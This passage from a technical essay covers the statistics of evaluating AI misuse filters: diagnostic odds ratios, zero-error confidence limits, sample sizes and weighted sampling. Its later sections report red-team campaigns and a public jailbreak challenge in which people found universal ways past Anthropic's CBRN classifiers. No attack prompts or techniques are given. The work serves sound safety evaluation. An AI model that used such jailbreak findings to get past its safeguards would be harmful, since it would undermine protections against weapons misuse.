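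The lower limits agree much better, ranging from 6 to 17. Opus flagged 11 of the 111 sequences, and all 11 were toxins. With a true DOR of 10, that would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is why the exact limit is 10. With a DOR of 1, it would happen less than once in ten million tests. The table therefore supports a DOR of at least about 10 for Opus in distinguishing toxins from benign sequences, but not a figure of 103.

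### Versions with an upper bound

Another way to avoid infinite values is to convert the DOR to a bounded scale, such as Yule's coefficients, the rescaled DOR of Chicco and colleagues, or the spam track's lam%.

None of them can distinguish between filters that share an infinite DOR, because each is calculated from the DOR alone. A filter that makes no errors has a lam% of 0%, but so does Opus, and so does Qwen3-next-80b, which missed 98 of 100 toxins.

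A bounded scale is more useful for showing an interval. Converted to lam%, the exact interval for Opus runs from 0% to 24%. Qwen's runs from 0% to 70%, which includes 50%, the value for a worthless filter. The interval for a filter with no errors on 1,000 prompts of each kind runs from 0% to 0.27%. All three estimates are 0%, but the upper ends of the intervals rank the filters sensibly.

### Pooling several test sets

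If a filter has no false alarms on one test set but some on others, an evaluator can combine the sets. Simply adding up the counts can distort the DOR when the sets differ, as the example with English and Thai prompts showed. The Mantel–Haenszel method compares harmful and benign items only within each set:

pooled DOR = sum of (TP × TN / N) / sum of (FP × FN / N)

A set with no false alarms adds zero to the bottom sum but still adds to the top one, so it raises the pooled DOR without making it infinite. Suppose the example filter, which has a DOR of 931 on 2,000 prompts, is run on a second set, where it misses 10 of 200 harmful prompts and flags none of 200 benign ones. The top sum is then 465.5 + 95 and the bottom sum is 0.5 + 0, which gives a pooled DOR of 1,121. StatsDirect therefore offers an option to pool the uncorrected counts and apply a correction only at a later stage that needs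 one.

The pooled value is finite only if at least one set has both a miss and a false alarm. If one set has three misses and no false alarms, and another has four false alarms and no misses, the denominator is zero. The method also assumes that the filter has the same underlying DOR on every set, which is rarely true of safety test sets. For example, the language model Gemma had DORs from 12 to 99 on six public sets with the same base rate.

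Peto's method, another common way of pooling medical trials, also works without a correction, but it doesn't suit strong filters because it greatly underestimates large odds ratios. It estimates the log odds ratio by subtracting the expected number of true positives from the observed number, then dividing by the variance that the number of true positives would have if the DOR were 1. According to StatsDirect, the method performs well when events are rare and the groups are of similar size. For the example filter, however, it gives a DOR of 41 instead of 931, and for a filter with no errors on the same 2,000 prompts, it gives about 55.

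Bivariate models do not assume a single DOR. They treat the detections and false alarms in each set as binomial counts, each with its own rate. The log odds of the two rates vary from set to set according to a joint normal distribution, whose averages and spread the model estimates. A set with no false alarms enters as a count, such as 0 out of 200, so fitting the model does not require taking the logarithm of zero. The other sets help to determine how low that set's false alarm rate is likely to be.

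These models need a fair number of test sets. Takwoingi, Guo and colleagues (2015) write that researchers recommend them for pooling studies of medical tests, but that they may fail to converge or give unreliable estimates when there are few studies or many zeros. Evaluations of misuse filters often have both problems, since they tend to use few test sets and a strong filter may make no errors of one kind on most of them. If it makes no errors of that kind on any set, pooling can raise the lower limit for the DOR, but the upper limit remains infinite unless a prior or a correction makes it finite.

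## How much testing does a near-perfect filter need?

To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than one in 1,000 harmful prompts, an evaluator needs to test it on about 3,000 harmful prompts without a miss. Showing that it flags fewer than one in 1,000 benign prompts takes about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm. Both figures assume that the prompts are independent random draws, but prompts from attackers who adapt to the filter are not.

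### The rule of three

As shown earlier, a filter with a miss rate of m has a chance of (1 − m)^n of catching all of n independent harmful prompts. The upper limit on the miss rate is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When m is small, log(1 − m) is close to −m. The logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so m is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced physicians to this "rule of three" in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) because some surgeons were claiming complication rates of zero. Having no complications in 100 operations is compatible with a true rate of 3%.

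Iyer (2015), a statistician at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, considers the rule of three accurate enough from about 30 trials. With ten error-free trials, it gives an upper limit of 30% on the error rate, while the exact limit is 26%. For other confidence levels, he replaces the 3 in the numerator with 2.3 (90%), 4.6 (99%) or 6.9 (99.9%).

The exact formula is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which works for any number of errors. If a filter makes k misses, the one-sided upper limit is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of 5%. Each miss therefore increases the number of harmful prompts needed to show a miss rate below 0.1%:

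| Misses observed | Harmful prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which raises the numerator for zero errors from 3 to 3.7. For no misses in 1,000 prompts, this raises the upper limit from 0.30% to 0.37%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, which uses a Beta(½, ½) prior, performed best on yes-or-no results. For no misses in 1,000 prompts, the upper limit is 0.38% with the Wilson interval and 0.25% with the Jeffreys interval.

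### Planning for a few misses

The smallest test that could show a miss rate below 0.1% uses 2,995 harmful prompts and allows no misses. Most filters with miss rates below 0.1% would fail it. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of passing, and a filter would need a true miss rate of about one in 13,400 to have an 80% chance. To give the 0.05% filter an 80% chance, an evaluator would need about 19,400 harmful prompts and could allow up to 12 misses.

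Existing safety tests are much smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight test suites for language models, and the largest had 2,100 items. The arithmetic is the same for a model's harmful answers as for a filter's misses. A model that gave no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench could still have a harmful-answer rate of up to 0.57%. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, tested a biosecurity filter on only 30 harmful and 30 safe prompts. Even if a filter caught all 30 harmful prompts, its miss rate could be as high as 9.5%.

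Comparing the harm rates of two systems takes more prompts than setting a limit on the rate for one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs 3,679 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. By the same formula, detecting a drop from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 37,000 prompts per system.

### Thirty million exchanges

An evaluator can write or collect 3,000 harmful prompts, but the resulting limit applies only to prompts of that kind. A random sample of real traffic avoids this problem but requires far more labeling. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, finding 3,000 harmful ones takes about 30 million exchanges, and somebody has to label all of them to find the misses. At one minute per exchange, that takes 500,000 hours.

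False alarms are much easier to study, because almost every random exchange is benign. About 30,000 exchanges without a false alarm would show a false alarm rate below 0.01%. But when harmful requests are very rare, precision may still be highly uncertain. *The First Positive* gives a medical example in which one person in 250,000 has the condition. If the test raises no false alarms in 13,000 cases, its estimated precision is 100%, but a single false alarm would have cut that estimate to 4.9%.

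Using the upper limit as the false alarm rate doesn't work well either. In the medical example, the rule of three would give a precision of 1.7%, which is a worst case, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious values can backfire in later calculations. It recommends choosing a prior based on what is already known, then using the whole distribution of plausible rates.

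### From two zero counts to a lower limit on the DOR

If a filter makes no errors, an evaluator can put the upper limits for both error rates into the DOR formula to get a lower limit on the DOR. For 95% confidence that both limits hold, each needs a confidence level of about 97.5%. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, each limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/1,000), or 0.368%, and

DOR ≥ (0.99632 / 0.00368)² ≈ 73,000

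The 0.5 correction would report 4.0 million for the same result. These are the limits for error-free results on sets of different sizes:

| Harmful items | Benign items | Miss rate below | False alarm rate below | DOR at least (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,980 | 16.8% | 0.19% | 2,600 |
| 233 (AegisSafetyTest) | 126 | 1.6% | 2.9% | 2,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.37% | 0.37% | 73,000 |
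| 1,734 (BeaverTails) | 1,287 | 0.21% | 0.29% | 164,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.037% | 0.037% | 7.3 million |

Ten times as many prompts in both classes raise the limit about a hundredfold, because both error limits shrink by a factor of ten.

This method is pessimistic because it combines two rule-of-three limits, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining them compounds their pessimism. If both error rates really were 0.368%, a test on 2,000 prompts would produce no errors only 0.06% of the time. The exact conditional method gives a lower limit of 135,000 for the same result. A direct calculation gives a lower limit of about 445,000, because any filter with a smaller DOR has less than a 5% chance of making no errors on these prompts. A filter with a DOR of 445,000 is most likely to make no errors when both error rates are 0.15%, and its chance is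 then 0.9985^2,000, or about 5%. The method that gives 73,000 also gives a limit for each error rate, which an operator needs anyway.

### The rule of 30

A test with no errors gives an upper limit on the error rate, but a stable estimate of the rate requires some errors. Biometrics researchers, who test systems that recognize fingerprints, faces and voices, use Doddington's "rule of 30". *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) states that a test needs at least 30 errors for 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. For example, with 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials, the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%. Iyer cites a voice recognition paper for the rule, *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Doddington, Przybocki and colleagues, 2000).

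A count of k rare errors has a standard deviation of about √k, so its relative standard deviation is about 1/√k. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side, so 30 errors give a margin of 1.645/√30, or about 30%. Narrowing the margin to 10% takes about 270 errors, nine times as many.

Iyer sets the size of a test by dividing 30 by the expected error rate. He advises against simply testing until 30 errors appear, because the size of the test then can't be known in advance. For a filter with an expected miss rate of 0.1%, the rule implies 30,000 harmful prompts. Finding that many would take about 300 million random exchanges if one in 10,000 is harmful.

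A precise estimate of the DOR requires enough misses and enough false alarms. With 30 of each, the standard error of the log DOR is about √(1/30 + 1/30), or 0.26, so the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 1.7 times the estimate.

### Prompts that resemble each other

Both rules are too optimistic when trials are related. Mansfield and Wayman note that ten samples from each of 100 people give less certainty than one sample from each of 1,000 people. Safety test sets have the same problem when many of their prompts come from one template.

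Kaur describes a standard adjustment. If prompts come in groups of g, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the evaluator divides the number of prompts by

1 + (g − 1) × ρ

With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones. This is a rough guide, and for a confidence interval Kaur recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.

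Testers who sample several answers to each prompt must also decide whether to count prompts or answers. Anthropic sampled five answers from Claude 2 for each of 328 prompts, and reported that four prompts led to an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The share of harmful answers, which matters more to users, is unknown because Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

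### Looking for misses where they are likely

Weighted sampling can reduce the labeling work. Reviewers label a larger share of the exchanges that look risky, then reweight the results to correct for the uneven selection.

Suppose a filter screens ten million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and misses ten. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would contain 0.01 misses on average, so reviewers would almost certainly find none. Now suppose a separate model gives every unflagged request a risk score, and eight of the ten misses are among the 10,000 requests with the highest scores. Reviewers label 5,000 of these at random, plus 5,000 of the other 9.99 million. They would find about four misses in the high-risk group, and each would count as two in the estimate because they labeled half of that group.

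Reviewers would probably find no misses in the low-risk group, but finding none in 5,000 requests would only show that misses make up less than 0.06% of the group. The group is so large that it could still contain almost 6,000 misses. The filter caught 990 harmful requests, so without further assumptions its detection rate could be as low as 14%. Weighted sampling is good at finding examples of misses, but it can show that misses are rare only if reviewers also label a great many low-risk requests or have good reason to trust the risk scores.

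Pinterest already uses such a method daily to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant ensures that items with very low scores can still be selected. A language model then labels the sample. Very uneven weights can make the estimate less precise, so the system also reports an effective sample size. The paper also shows how to correct for wrong labels using the labeler's error rates.

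*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) measured the savings in labels on six datasets. The method divides the items into groups and, within each group, samples more heavily from those the classifier is likely to get wrong. On a private dataset with an error rate of 0.44%, the mean squared error with 500 labels was 6.3 times lower than under random sampling, which would need about 3,200 labels to match it. On a dataset of credit defaults, it was only 1.4 times lower. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling by score without groups did slightly worse than random sampling, because the scores predicted the errors poorly.

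Weighting a sample does not add evidence. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) tests a model that looks for mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes. Reviewers found one miss, which counted as 4.9 after weighting, and 27 true negatives, which counted as 1,477. There were no false alarms, but treating the 27 reports as a simple random sample would only put the false alarm rate below 10.5%.

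Researchers use a similar idea to estimate how often a language model itself produces a rare harmful answer. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) let the model write many answers in parallel, repeatedly shift computing effort to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to turn harmful, and use weights to correct for this selection. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a tiny probability into a chain of larger ones that are easier to estimate. Neither method measures a filter's misses, but an evaluator could adapt them by defining the rare event as a harmful answer that the filter passes.

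### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's tests of its own misuse filters show that a handful of failures can establish little, even after hundreds of thousands of attempts. These filters, called "constitutional classifiers", are trained on artificial examples that follow a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions, all aimed at misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

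The oldest version checks requests and answers separately. The "exchange classifier" checks each answer together with its request. The two-stage version runs a filter that takes little compute on everything, then a better filter on whatever the first one flags. The production version replaces the first filter with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the main model's internal signals.

Anthropic paid outside testers, known as red-teamers, to attack each version. The testers received eight forbidden questions and looked for one strategy that would work on all of them. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

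| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) |

The intervals are calculated from the published counts and assume that the number of discoveries follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events. For 13 vulnerabilities, the lower limit is 6.9, the expected number at which finding 13 or more has a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is 22.2, the expected number at which finding 13 or fewer has that same probability. Dividing both limits by 0.695 million queries gives 10.0 and 32.0 vulnerabilities per million queries.

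All four intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, but a direct test of the oldest version against the newest is also inconclusive. Red-teamers found 14 vulnerabilities in these two versions, and the production version received 22.2% of the queries. If both were equally vulnerable, the chance that the production version would have at most one of the 14 is

0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15

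The production version's rate could be anywhere from less than 0.01 times to 1.8 times the old version's rate. If the observed rates were the true ones, an evaluator would need about 800,000 queries per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The three newer versions together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Comparing this rate with the oldest version's gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.045, which is modest evidence that the newer designs are harder to break. But the campaigns differed. For the two-stage and production versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave red-teamers sample questions with grading guides. The filters also protected different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much for the first comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that attack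 success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing, which depends on the mix of attacks and the definition of success.

### Why these figures do not give a DOR

The production version flagged 0.05% of real traffic during a one-month trial. It may be tempting to combine this figure with one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, which would give

(197,999 / 1) × (0.9995 / 0.0005) ≈ 396 million

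This number is meaningless, because neither input is an error rate. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the filter flagged, and without labels we can't tell how many of those flags were correct. Even if every flag was wrong, though, the false alarm rate on that traffic was at most about 0.05%.

The red-team figure divides successful strategies by queries, so its numerator and denominator count different things. A red-teamer may send thousands of queries while developing one strategy. A strategy that worked on four of the eight questions would produce several misses but would not count as a high-risk vulnerability. To calculate a DOR, Anthropic would have to label individual exchanges as harmful or benign.

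Another experiment in the paper comes closer. The researchers set a probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations and ran it on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. If 1.4% were the miss rate and 0.1% the false alarm rate, the DOR would be about 70,000. But the 0.1% includes any correct refusals, and the 1.4% would be a miss rate only if every recorded exchange was harmful. Because the exchanges were already recorded, attackers also had no chance to adapt to the probe.

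### Attackers who learn from failure

The rule of three and the Poisson intervals assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Red-teamers break both assumptions because they learn from each refusal, so a thousand failures can make the next attempt more likely to succeed. Once somebody finds a strategy that works, other people can reuse it, and misses that were extremely rare may become common within a day.

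A public challenge in February 2025 shows how quickly a zero count can become outdated. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages to a protected model over seven days. For five days, nobody got past all eight questions. Four participants then succeeded on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a strategy that Anthropic judged universal. If the messages were spread evenly over the week, about 214,000 came in the first five days, and the rule of three would have put the success rate below one in 71,000. On the same assumption, the rate over the last two days was about one in 21,000, although the filter had not changed.

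Results also depend on who attacks. Nobody in the paid program for the two-stage version found a strategy that worked on all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the program found such strategies with substantial effort and automated tools.

Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, however many queries it includes. A second trial must be a new campaign, run by a different person or with a different random seed, and without any information from the first. Evidence accumulates slowly this way. Five independent campaigns without a success show, with 95% confidence, only that a campaign's chance of success is below 45%.

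A failed campaign can be strong evidence that a system is safe if the campaign would probably have succeeded against a weak filter. In Kaur's example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. It therefore fails against 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, so a failure cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% and not 0.1%. To use this argument, an evaluator has to know how often the campaign succeeds against a system with a known weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report that success rate.
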